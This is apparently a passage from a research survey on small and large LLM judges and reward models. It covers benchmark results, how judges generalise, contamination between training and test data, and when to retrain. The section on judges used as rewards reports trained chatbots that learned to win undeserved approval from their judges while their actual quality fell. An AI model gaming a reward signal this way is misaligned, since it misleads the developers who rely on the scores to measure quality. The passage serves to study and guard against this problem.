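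Questions of taste have no correct answers, so a judge has to learn from people's choices. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied short stories that Reddit users had voted on. They trained a 32-billion-parameter evaluator, which matched the votes on 79% of new pairs, then used its verdicts as labels to train smaller judges. Before this training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model agreed with the evaluator on 60.0% of pairs. Reinforcement learning raised this to 83.2%, while two other training methods reached 64.7% at most.

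The 83.2% measures agreement with the evaluator, not with the voters. If the two models' errors were independent, the small judge would match the votes on about 69% of pairs (0.832 × 0.79 + 0.168 × 0.21).

Test accuracy was also a poor predictor of how useful the judges were for training. Raychev and colleagues used the judges to train story-writing models. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict had scored higher on the test pairs, but judges that gave only a verdict produced the better model in seven of eight matched comparisons. The 32-billion-parameter evaluator rated the stories, so human readers might disagree.

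When judges vary widely in quality, those that do well on correctness also tend to do well on taste. Malik and colleagues compared 17 of their own reward models and found a correlation of 0.89 between RewardBench 2 scores and accuracy in predicting users' votes from Chatbot Arena. But they chose models of widely varying quality, which tends to raise a correlation. The two kinds of test can still rank judges of similar strength differently.

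### Why RewardBench stopped separating strong models

Wang and colleagues concluded in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that RewardBench was no longer relevant for the best reward models. In RewardBench's maths pairs, the correct response put its final answer in a box and the wrong one put it after an "# Answer" heading, so a judge could pick the winner without checking the maths. GPT-4 had chosen the winners of some hard chat pairs, which favoured models trained on GPT-4's preferences. The best models also scored above 95%, leaving little room for improvement except by overfitting to the test.

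Some RewardBench prompts had also ended up in training data. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results when developers used the models to train chatbots.

The 2024 rankings are therefore mainly of historical interest. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, led Lambert and colleagues' list of open models. In results Chen and colleagues compiled for *RightDiff*, ArmoRM scored 90.4 on RewardBench and InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 87.6, both above GPT-4o's 86.7. On RM-Bench, which is designed to limit the influence of style, GPT-4o scored 72.5 and the two small models scored 67.7 and 67.1.

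RewardBench 2 restored some of the spread between models' scores, which were about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. It also better predicted how well a reward model would choose the best of 16 answers, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. It was much less reliable at predicting which reward model would train the best chatbot, particularly when the reward model and the chatbot came from different base models.

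### SLMJury: small models without training

*SLMJury* (Laddha and colleagues, June 2026) measures how well 16 small models judge before any training as judges. The models have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and come from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families. They judge single answers, not pairs. In the main experiment, the judge sees a question, the correct answer and another model's solution, and marks the solution correct or incorrect. A program determines the true label by comparing the solution's final answer with the correct one.

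Each judge made 64,824 of these judgments across eight datasets in maths, science and general reasoning. Thirteen of the 16 did so twice, once with a limit of ten tokens and once with room for 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Some of the average accuracy scores were:

| Model | 10 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 67.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 84.1% | 86.0% |
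| Qwen3 4B | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 89.0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 89.5% | 87.9% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.6% | 87.2% |

Within the Qwen3 family, scores rose a lot with size up to about 4 billion parameters. Going from 4 to 14 billion added less than two points to the best score.

On average, more reasoning helped the smallest models and slightly hurt the largest, but the effect varied by subject. On maths, eight of the 13 judges did better with the ten-token limit, probably because a judge that has the correct answer only needs to compare two numbers. On general reasoning, eight of the 13 did better with more tokens. Qwen3 4B's score rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a word such as "it" refers to. Jayarao and colleagues found that thinking helped most on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, but their judges had no answer key.

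The best judges scored 92 to 97% on maths but 76 to 80% on HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text. The gap between maths and general reasoning was about ten points for Phi-4 and the Qwen3 models. For Qwen2.5 7B it was 37 points (95.9% and 58.7% under the ten-token limit), so a developer who tested that model only on maths would badly overestimate how well it judges general reasoning.

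The maths scores are less impressive than they look, because most of the solutions were right. The two models that wrote them solved 95.5% and 82.5% of the problems in GSM8K, one of the three maths datasets, so a judge that marked every solution correct would score about 89% on that dataset.

Reasoning had mixed effects when the judges scored open-ended text. On MT-Bench conversations, Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 trained to reason at length, gave scores that had a correlation of 0.57 with those of two much larger models, compared with 0.21 for Phi-4. On summaries scored by people, Phi-4 did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.52 compared with 0.48 for Phi-4-Reasoning. Laddha and colleagues conclude that reliable evaluation does not require large commercial models, but they tested no commercial judges, so the study supports this only indirectly.

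### Small and large judges under one procedure

Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, ran all four public tests under the same procedure in October 2026. The scores are ordinary accuracy, and the RewardBench 2 results leave out the questions with several right answers:

| Judge | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
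| CLM (8B) | 54.9 | 35.1 | 50.8 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 77.8 | 67.5 | 67.6 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 86.8 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 61.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 97.6 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 76.4 |

Quadrupling the size of Qwen3 added nine points on RewardBench but almost nothing on JudgeBench, so RewardBench can evidently still separate weaker judges. A 64-token limit kept both models from reasoning at length, which may have held back the larger one on difficult problems.

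Training affected scores more than size did. Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model trained on 26 million pairs, beat the 32-billion-parameter model by 11 to 20 points, though it gives no explanations.

CLM has 8 billion parameters too, but it scored close to chance on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. It writes no text and chooses the response whose numerical representation best matches the question. Swapping the order of the responses changed its choice in only 0.02% of cases, compared with 21.9% for Qwen3-8B, so a judge can be consistent without being accurate. Other models that return probabilities instead of text do much better. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports accuracy of up to 89.0% for open models of this kind on a mixture of RewardBench, JudgeBench and a test for invented facts.

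The flip rate also makes it possible to convert between the two kinds of accuracy. When a judge changes its verdict after a swap, exactly one of its two verdicts is right, so with no ties:

consistent accuracy = average accuracy − (flip rate / 2)

If Qwen3-8B's flip rate on JudgeBench matched its overall rate of 21.9%, its ordinary accuracy of 61.1% would correspond to a consistent accuracy of about 50%. A trained judge with a consistent accuracy of 52% may therefore be better than an untrained one with an ordinary accuracy of 61%.

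### Trained small judges and newer large models

Two papers from late 2026 report results for small judges that write explanations. Sun and colleagues compared DeCert with other judges, and Chen and colleagues tested *RightDiff* in two sizes:

| Judge | Parameters | RM-Bench (ordinary) | JudgeBench (consistent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCert, on Qwen3 | 8B | 76.2 | 52.0 |
| RewardAnything | 8B | 71.7 | 51.1 |
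| R-Align | 8B | 72.8 | 48.6 |
| Nemotron-30B-A3B, a general reasoning model | 30B | 71.6 | 48.0 |
| RightDiff, on Qwen3 | 8B | 76.1 | – |
| RightDiff, on Qwen3 | 4B | 74.1 | – |

The trained 8-billion-parameter judges matched or beat a general model almost four times their size. A version of *RightDiff* half the size scored only two points lower on RM-Bench and 1.3 points lower on RewardBench, where the larger version scored 86.1 in ordinary accuracy.

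Stronger general models set a higher standard. *Skill-RM* (2026) gave two newer Qwen models written evaluation procedures and compared them with trained judges:

| Judge | RewardBench 2 (ordinary) | RM-Bench (ordinary) | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B), scores only | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero, on Qwen3-8B | 73.4 | 83.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B with Skill-RM | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
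| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B with Skill-RM | 82.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 |

The JudgeBench column may mix ordinary and consistent accuracy. This matters little for Skywork-Reward-V2, whose scores do not depend on the order of the responses, but it could change the other scores by several points. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) cautions that RM-Bench scores from pairwise judges and from models that score responses separately are not directly comparable.

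Even so, the small reward model scored about the same as the 27-billion-parameter general model, while the small judge that writes its reasoning scored 8 to 12 points lower. The 122-billion-parameter model beat the 27-billion-parameter one only on JudgeBench, so a larger model was again not always better.

These tables contain no commercial flagship released in the second half of 2026. Many papers on small judges still compare them with GPT-4o, which is now a weak baseline. Tan and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 80.9% on JudgeBench under the both-orders rule, compared with 56.6% for GPT-4o. On *LigBench*, where models pick the higher-rated of two research ideas, GPT-4o's ordinary accuracy was 54.9% and Gemini 3 Pro's was 80.6%.

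The closest evidence on newer commercial models is mixed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026) found that judges from the GPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini families were more accurate than open-weight judges on RewardBench, but their lead largely disappeared on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons. Han and Kim's test with Chatbot Arena votes included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, but no small open judges.

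### Differences between subjects

Two judges with similar overall scores can have very different strengths. In the *RightDiff* comparison, a version of JudgeLRM built on Qwen3-8B scored 74.4 on RM-Bench and *RightDiff* scored 76.1. But JudgeLRM scored 86.4 on maths and 54.2 on chat, while *RightDiff* scored 75.9 and 73.1. A developer would want JudgeLRM for checking maths homework and *RightDiff* for checking facts in everyday conversation.

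The same applies to comparisons with large models. When Malik and colleagues published RewardBench 2 in 2025, Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 84.1 overall, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5, but Gemini led on maths by 89.8 to 77.6.

Training a small model on one task can close most of the gap with a much larger model. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) compared Qwen3.5 9B with Claude Opus 5 at sorting documents into categories. Training on the operator's own documents raised the small model's accuracy from 80.6% to 91.1%, compared with 92.3% for Opus 5. In *OSReward* (2026), a trained 9-billion-parameter model matched the average of the closed commercial models at judging AI agents that operate computers. Both tasks had a narrow standard and training examples that closely resembled the test, but neither involved choosing between two responses.

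## How trained judges hold up on new models, new questions and new uses

A judge that does well on a public test may still do badly at a job the test did not cover. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) argued in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that fine-tuning causes this, because training on one kind of judgment turns a language model into a classifier, which sorts inputs into fixed categories and no longer follows other instructions.

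### Judges outside their training format

Huang and colleagues ran four released judges on one another's tests. JudgeLM and PandaLM compare two responses, and Prometheus scores one. Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter judge trained on human preference labels, can do both. The table gives accuracy on the two pairwise tests and correlation with GPT-4's scores on the Prometheus test:

| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Prometheus test |
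|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B, choosing between two | 24.6% | 29.0% | – |
| Prometheus-13B, scoring each response | 54.2% | 45.3% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 |

Changing the task format hurt the trained judges' performance the most. JudgeLM was almost as accurate as PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, and Auto-J was more accurate than either. But when JudgeLM and PandaLM had to score single responses, their correlations were less than half of Prometheus's. When Prometheus had to choose between two responses, it did worse than random guessing among A, B and a tie. It did much better when it scored each response separately and the higher score won, so the unfamiliar task, rather than an inability to assess quality, caused much of the problem.

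JudgeLM and PandaLM also still gave their verdict first when told to explain before giving it. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%, though it also cut GPT-4's from 75.8% to 64.9%.

Huang and colleagues also report that instructions to judge one quality, such as safety, made little difference to Auto-J and Prometheus. Their figures support this for factual accuracy and toxicity, but on SALAD-Bench, a set of safety comparisons, these instructions raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, still well below GPT-4's 98.8%.

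The worst results came from LLMBar's four sets of misleading pairs, where the wrong response is more polished. Every trained judge scored below 50% on every set, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%.

All these comparisons were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not with the judges' own base models. They show that the small judges of 2023 were less flexible than GPT-4, but not that fine-tuning had made them less flexible. PandaLM's base model, LLaMA-7B, had not been trained to follow instructions in the first place. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compared six later judges, including Prometheus 2 and two sizes of JudgeLRM, with their base models. Most of the six judged hard material more consistently than their base models did. The comparison did not measure accuracy, but it counts against the idea that fine-tuning generally does harm.

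### Are trained judges only classifiers?

Huang and colleagues tested the classifier claim more directly by training three new judges on each of the four datasets:

- **A judge that writes.** Vicuna-7B learned to produce its judgments as text.
- **A judge that only labels.** The same model had its text output replaced by a layer that returns a label or a score.
- **A much smaller labelling judge.** DeBERTa, a language model about one-twentieth the size, reads text but does not write it.

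On JudgeLM's test their accuracies were 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%, so the ability to write added almost nothing. The exception was Auto-J's test, where DeBERTa scored 31.7% and the writing judge 47.6%. Many of that test's inputs probably exceeded DeBERTa's 512-token limit.

The three judges also agreed more with one another than with GPT-4. On JudgeLM's test, the F1 score was 83 to 85 between any two judges and 64 to 65 between a judge and GPT-4. On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with one another and at about 0.63 with GPT-4's. Huang and colleagues concluded that all three were classifiers fitted to the same labels.

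The agreement among the judges shows that the training data affected their verdicts more than the model's design did. It does not show that they had learned something shallow, since three judges that had all learned to check arithmetic would also agree about the price of twelve pens. The LLMBar results are better evidence of shallow learning, because the judges had to ignore polish on that benchmark and failed to do so.

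Being a classifier does not in itself make a model a poor judge. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 "decision models", which return probabilities instead of text. On five sets of comparisons, five of the 14 were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 run without reasoning. The best scored 84.6% on JudgeBench, against 84.4% for GPT-5.6. These models answer many kinds of question, so they lack the narrow training that Huang and colleagues criticised. Their judging accuracy correlated closely with their scores on two general leaderboards that contain no judging tasks.

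The smallest decision model in the main comparison, Kev-4B, scored only 66.6%. A general model of the same size, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 65.6% when it answered at once and 84.0% when it reasoned first. Small classifiers seem to struggle on hard problems because they cannot work through the answer. This problem is different from overfitting to one task, and broader training data would not fully fix it.

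### Training on several tasks

Later developers responded to the format problem by training one judge on several formats. Wang and colleagues tested SFR-Judge, one such judge, on 13 benchmarks:

| Judge | Comparing pairs (accuracy) | Scoring (correlation) | Yes-or-no questions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge-8B | 80.9% | 0.68 | 85.4% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 69.0% | 0.58 | 43.6% |
| Auto-J-13B | 65.6% | 0.37 | 43.9% |
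| GPT-4o | 76.8% | 0.75 | 85.5% |

A small judge can evidently handle three formats. But SFR-Judge had trained on all three, so the table does not show how well it would do on a fourth. Prometheus 2 and Auto-J had no training on yes-or-no questions and got fewer than half of them right. These results support Huang and colleagues on formats, since the later SFR-Judge was not tested on an unfamiliar one.

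The evidence that trained judges generalize is stronger for new prompt wording and new criteria. Wang and colleagues report that SFR-Judge's accuracy varied little when they used evaluation prompts it had not seen in training. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), which trained judges on five tasks, cites earlier evidence that broadly trained judges can handle unfamiliar tasks and criteria.

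The training method may matter as well as the range of tasks. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that were trained to assess one image at a time and then had to choose the better of two. The judge trained by supervised fine-tuning did poorly, even though the questions were familiar. The one trained by reinforcement learning adapted, with a macro-F1 of 82.2% on safety but only 60.6% on whether an image matched its description. Reinforcement learning does not train a judge to reproduce set wording, which may leave it less tied to one format. It is an open question whether the same holds for small judges of text.

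### Responses from stronger models

Even if the format stays the same, the responses a judge sees can change as chatbots improve. Singh and colleagues simulated this with two sets of questions with known answers: DeepScaleR, which has about 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics.

They sampled 20 answers to each question from a range of open models, which fell into two groups. On DeepScaleR, the weak group, including Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, answered correctly 17% to 26% of the time. The strong group, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, answered correctly 42% to 50% of the time. The strong models were generally newer.

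As in JudgeBench, each comparison paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model. The weak and strong sets used the same questions, so differences in question difficulty could not distort the results. GPT-4o wrote the training judgments. Singh and colleagues then trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B) with SFT, with DPO and with both losses together. They never trained a judge on its own base model's answers.

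Their measures all compare consistent accuracies. Let A(weak, strong) be the consistent accuracy of a judge trained on weak models' responses and tested on strong models' responses, and so on for the other combinations:

FutureProof = A(weak, strong) − A(weak, weak)

RefreshAdvantage = A(strong, strong) − A(weak, strong)

BackCompatibility = A(strong, weak) − A(weak, weak)

CompatibilityShift = A(strong, weak) − A(strong, strong)

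FutureProof measures how an old judge's performance changes when it judges stronger responses. RefreshAdvantage measures how much retraining improves performance on those responses. BackCompatibility measures how performance on old responses changes when the retrained judge replaces the old one. CompatibilityShift measures how the retrained judge's performance changes when it judges weak responses instead of strong ones.

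The raw scores on DeepScaleR questions that were absent from training were:

| Base model | Training | A(weak, weak) | A(weak, strong) | A(strong, weak) | A(strong, strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 |
| Llama 8B | DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Llama 8B | Both | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Ministral 8B | DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
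| Ministral 8B | Both | 56.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral 24B | SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Mistral 24B | DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 24B | Both | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Every judge trained on weak responses did worse on strong ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The untrained models also did worse on the strong responses, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, and the average drop was about 3.5 points for both groups. Most of the trained judges' drop may therefore be because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot, though Singh and colleagues take it as a failure to generalise.

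RefreshAdvantage is better evidence that old training data was holding the judges back, because it compares two judges on the same responses. Retraining helped in all nine cases, by an average of 4.1 points. The gain was at most 2 points with SFT, 4.3 to 7.0 with DPO alone, and 4.0 to 7.6 with both losses.

In the raw scores, the 7.6-point gain is for Ministral 8B with both losses. Singh and colleagues attribute it to Mistral 24B with DPO, which gained 4.4 points. Llama 8B gained the most from DPO alone, so the scores don't support the paper's claim that larger judges gained more from retraining with DPO.

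The retrained judges were usually adequate replacements for the old ones. On weak models' responses, they scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the old ones. All except the Llama judge trained with SFT did better on strong models' responses than on weak models' responses. The untrained models showed the opposite pattern.

The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where Singh and colleagues trained only the two Mistral-family models. FutureProof losses ranged from 0.1 to 1.8 points, and retraining added 1.3 to 4.4 points. Each test set had 2,500 pairs, so a difference of less than about 2.7 points between two sets could be chance. All six losses were below that threshold, although they were all in the same direction.

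Singh and colleagues also tried a cheaper update, in which a judge trained on weak responses with DPO received one more pass of training on strong ones. The scores were:

| Base model | Strong responses: old judge | Updated | Retrained from scratch | Weak responses: old judge | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 | 39.4 | 40.1 |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 | 56.4 | 55.3 |
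| Mistral 24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 | 68.6 | 66.8 |

The update's raw scores were about four points below those of full retraining for all three models, although the paper describes it as nearly matching full retraining for Ministral and Mistral. The update narrowed the gap between strong and weak responses, but for Ministral this was only because the judge got worse on the weak ones. On this evidence, retraining from scratch is the better choice for a developer who has the resources.

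### Questions outside the training set

Singh and colleagues measured the effect of new questions separately. They tested each judge on new responses to questions from its training set, and on responses to questions it had never seen. The responses in both tests came from the same group of models as its training data:

QuestionGen = accuracy on unseen questions − accuracy on seen questions

On DeepScaleR, 17 of the 18 judges did worse on unseen questions. The exception was Ministral 8B trained with SFT on strong responses, which scored 0.6 points higher. The losses for judges trained on strong responses show how much they depended on the training method:

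| Base model | SFT | DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −4.2 | −2.8 | −5.9 |
| Ministral 8B | +0.6 | −5.5 | −6.4 |
| Mistral 24B | −2.4 | −9.4 | −10.2 |

On MMLU-Pro, all 12 judges scored lower on unseen questions than on seen ones, by 1.1 to 4.5 points. The untrained models' scores on the two sets differed by at most 1.7 points, so unequal difficulty cannot explain most of these losses.

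A judge that trained on the pens problem may have learned that the answer is $8. It can then mark any new pair of responses by looking for that figure, without working out the answer. This would explain why the judges most accurate on seen questions dropped the most on unseen ones. Mistral 24B with both losses fell from 81.3% to 71.1%, which was still the best score on unseen questions among all the judges tested on strong responses. A large drop is therefore a reason to distrust a judge's score on seen questions, but not necessarily to choose another judge.

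Familiarity with the questions can also be useful to a company that asks its chatbot the same 500 questions after every update, which could train its judge on them. This is harmful only if the company then cites the judge's score on those questions as evidence of how the judge handles new ones. Public tests have the same problem when their questions leak into training data.

### Judges used as rewards

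Training another model is a harder use for a judge than ranking answers, because the model learns to produce more of whatever the judge rates highly, including responses the judge rates highly by mistake. Ordinary test pairs contain few examples of those mistakes.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, researchers at Meta and Yale studied how well trained judges work as a source of rewards for training chatbots. They used gpt-oss-120b's scores, from 0 to 9, as the standard of quality and trained judges on them, starting from Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges learned to give a score without reasoning first. Others learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores, and were then trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained a chatbot with each judge's rewards and had gpt-oss-120b score the chatbot's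 responses to 1,000 new prompts.

The agreement column gives each judge's Krippendorff's alpha with gpt-oss-120b, multiplied by 100, on 738 test examples:

| Judge | Agreement | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
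| 8B, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Failed to reach a high level |

The 14-billion-parameter judge had higher agreement than the 4-billion-parameter one, so a developer choosing on agreement alone would have picked it. But it kept giving higher marks to the chatbots trained with it, most of them close to the maximum, while gpt-oss-120b's marks for the same chatbots fell. Using larger non-reasoning judges delayed this decline but did not prevent it. The 4-billion-parameter judge and the judge trained by reinforcement learning alone differed by a tenth of a point in agreement but produced very different results when used as rewards.

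The judge that learned to reason by reinforcement alone also failed, so reasoning was not enough. Longer reasoning helped. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 980 tokens per judgment trained better chatbots than versions that wrote about 200 or 43. A 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge did not prevent a decline, but the decline was less severe than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

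The main experiments used judges that score one response at a time, but a smaller experiment with pairwise judges found the same pattern. The reasoning judge matched gpt-oss-120b's choices on 94.8% of pairs and the non-reasoning judge on 90.0%, but only training with the reasoning judge produced a chatbot that gpt-oss-120b continued to rate highly. Training with pairwise judges took about six times as long as with single-response judges, because the judge had to compare each answer with all the others in its group.

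However, a high rating from gpt-oss-120b did not prove quality, because some of the trained models had learned to win undeserved approval from judges, including gpt-oss-120b itself and a commercial model that played no part in their training. The study shows that test agreement is a poor guide to how training will turn out, but it does not show that the small reasoning judges are safe to use as rewards.

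Lai and colleagues found a similar gap between judges that explain their verdicts. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, a specialised 32-billion-parameter judge, scored within 0.6 points of each other on HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference. But when each supplied the rewards for training a Qwen3-8B chatbot, the chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got sharply worse. The main difference they found between the judges was how often correct verdicts came with unsound reasons, which on HelpSteer3 was 59% of the time for RRM-32B and 40% for Qwen3-14B.

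They then trained their own 8-billion-parameter judges and used them to train further chatbots:

| Judge supplying the reward | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Chatbot's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained as a judge | 82.7 | 58.1 |
| Rewarded for correct verdicts | 89.2 | 57.6 |
| Rewarded for correct verdicts with sound reasons | 89.8 | 59.7 |

Rewarding verdicts alone made the judge 6.5 points more accurate on the test but slightly worse at training chatbots. Across all the judges compared, verdict accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the chatbots' results, depending on the test. When a verdict counted as correct only if its reasons were also sound, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96. These figures rest on a handful of judges, whose accuracies on HelpSteer3 all fell between about 73% and 76%, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote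 the reference reasons and checked the judges' reasons against them, so the measure of soundness depends on one model's judgment.

Reward models that give only a score can have the same problem. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 beat the other candidates on RewardBench 2, but models trained on its scores were significantly worse in early experiments, so the developers chose Qwen3 235B instead. For this kind of training, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own base model rather than simply download the top-ranked model.

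### When to retest and retrain

The clearest time to retest a judge is when the models it evaluates change. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even SFR-Judge may need new labels as chatbots develop. How much accuracy a judge loses is hard to predict from a new model's strength, so a test on one new chatbot is weak evidence about the next. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested general models as judges of the novelty of research ideas. Their pairwise accuracy fell below chance in several cases once language models had written some of the ideas, and stronger idea writers did not always cause larger falls.

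Changing the judge's base model is another reason to retest. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared neighbouring sizes or versions of judges in 18 tests and found only two statistically reliable improvements, both from moving from Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen3 4B. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined judges that decide whether a document is relevant to a search. With the same prompt, newer versions of a model were not consistently better, and they sometimes made mistakes that earlier versions had not. These were prompted models, so a developer who retrains a judge on a new base has even more to check.

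A useful retest needs new responses from current chatbots, some questions that never appeared in training, and the exact format the judge will work in. It also needs enough pairs to detect small gains. For a judge with a consistent accuracy of 60%, a sample of 500 pairs has a margin of error of about 4.3 points, slightly more than the average gain from retraining on DeepScaleR. Running the old and new judges on the same pairs makes a difference of that size easier to detect.

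If a judge has become less accurate on responses from newer models, the DeepScaleR results support retraining it from scratch on current responses and including DPO in the training. If the new work is narrow, specialising a broad judge is an option that takes less compute. When SFR-Judge was trained further on answers based on supplied documents, the lowest value of β gave the best specialised judge, with little loss of accuracy on other tasks.

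A developer can also keep an older judge for the cases where it is confident and send the rest to a stronger model. Huang and colleagues measured JudgeLM-7B's confidence by how concentrated its token probabilities were, after adjusting for its base model's probabilities. Sending the less confident half of the cases to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on four tests from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's own 78.9%. With Subramanian's stronger decision models, sending 17% of LLMBar cases to Claude Opus 5.5 was enough to match its accuracy of 91.7%. On JudgeBench, the combination remained two to three points below Opus even when 41% to 60% of cases were sent to it.

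None of these checks is enough for a judge that will supply rewards. The Meta and Yale results suggest a short trial run instead, in which people or an unrelated judge periodically rate samples of the new model's answers. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the independent ratings stall or fall, the developer should stop the run and go back to an earlier version of the model.

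## Overlap between a judge's training data and its test sets

A test score is useful because it predicts how a judge will do on comparisons it has never seen. The prediction becomes unreliable when the training data contains test items or material close to them. The most direct overlap is an exact copy of a labelled test pair. The least direct occurs when the developer uses test scores to decide which version of the judge to release, even though the training and test sets share no text.

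### From copied pairs to selection on the test

| Overlap | Example with the pens problem | Can a text search find it? | Is the score fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same labelled pair | $8 against $24, with the verdict A | Yes | No |
| The same prompt with new responses | The same question, with answers of $8 and $6 | Yes | Only as a score on familiar questions |
| A paraphrase | "At two dollars for three, what would a dozen pens cost?" | Often not | Only as a score on familiar questions |
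| A different part of the same benchmark | Another question from the same set of price problems | Only where the wording repeats | Yes, if disclosed |
| The same labelling model | GPT-4 picked the winners of both the training and the test pairs | No | Yes, if disclosed as agreement with GPT-4 |
| Data or checkpoints chosen for their test scores | The developer keeps whichever version gets the most price problems right | No | Not without a second, unused test |

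A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.

A judge trained on a test pair can memorize the verdict. Training on the same question with different responses helps mainly when the question has a fixed answer, as all the questions in Singh and colleagues' experiment did. If the question asks for a poem, training on one pair of poems helps little in judging another.

Even a long text match may be harmless. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) describes a search for 44,000 test questions in a large collection of web text. Some questions overlapped heavily with the collection, but it was not always clear that the matching text revealed the answer.

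*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchleaking" for test examples that enter training. It uses "benchmaxxing" for optimising towards a benchmark without training on its test examples, for instance by generating similar questions or copying the answer format.

Training on one part of a benchmark and testing on another is common. Together AI, for example, trained and tested its judge on different items from RewardBench 2. The results for RM-NLHF suggest how much this helps. Wang and colleagues trained that 7-billion-parameter judge partly on HelpSteer3 and on LitBench, a set of creative-writing comparisons, and tested it on other parts of both. It beat RRM, an earlier judge with the same base model, by an average of 8.9 points on those two tests and 2.7 points on the other five. Differences in method or subject may explain some of the gap between the two averages. The comparison with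 the verdict-only version of RM-NLHF is safer, because both versions were trained on the same pairs.

If the same model labels a judge's training data and its test set, the judge scores higher when it repeats that model's mistakes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang et al.) raised this objection to the RewardBench pairs that GPT-4 labelled.

Choosing among versions of a judge by their test scores can inflate the reported score, and this is harder to detect than overlap because the training data may contain no test pairs. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a judge, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them on 350 pairs, the size of JudgeBench. Each score has a standard error of 2.1 points. If the versions made independent errors, the best of the ten would score about 83.3% on average. Real versions of one judge share many mistakes, so the inflation would usually be smaller, but it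 grows as the developer tries more versions.

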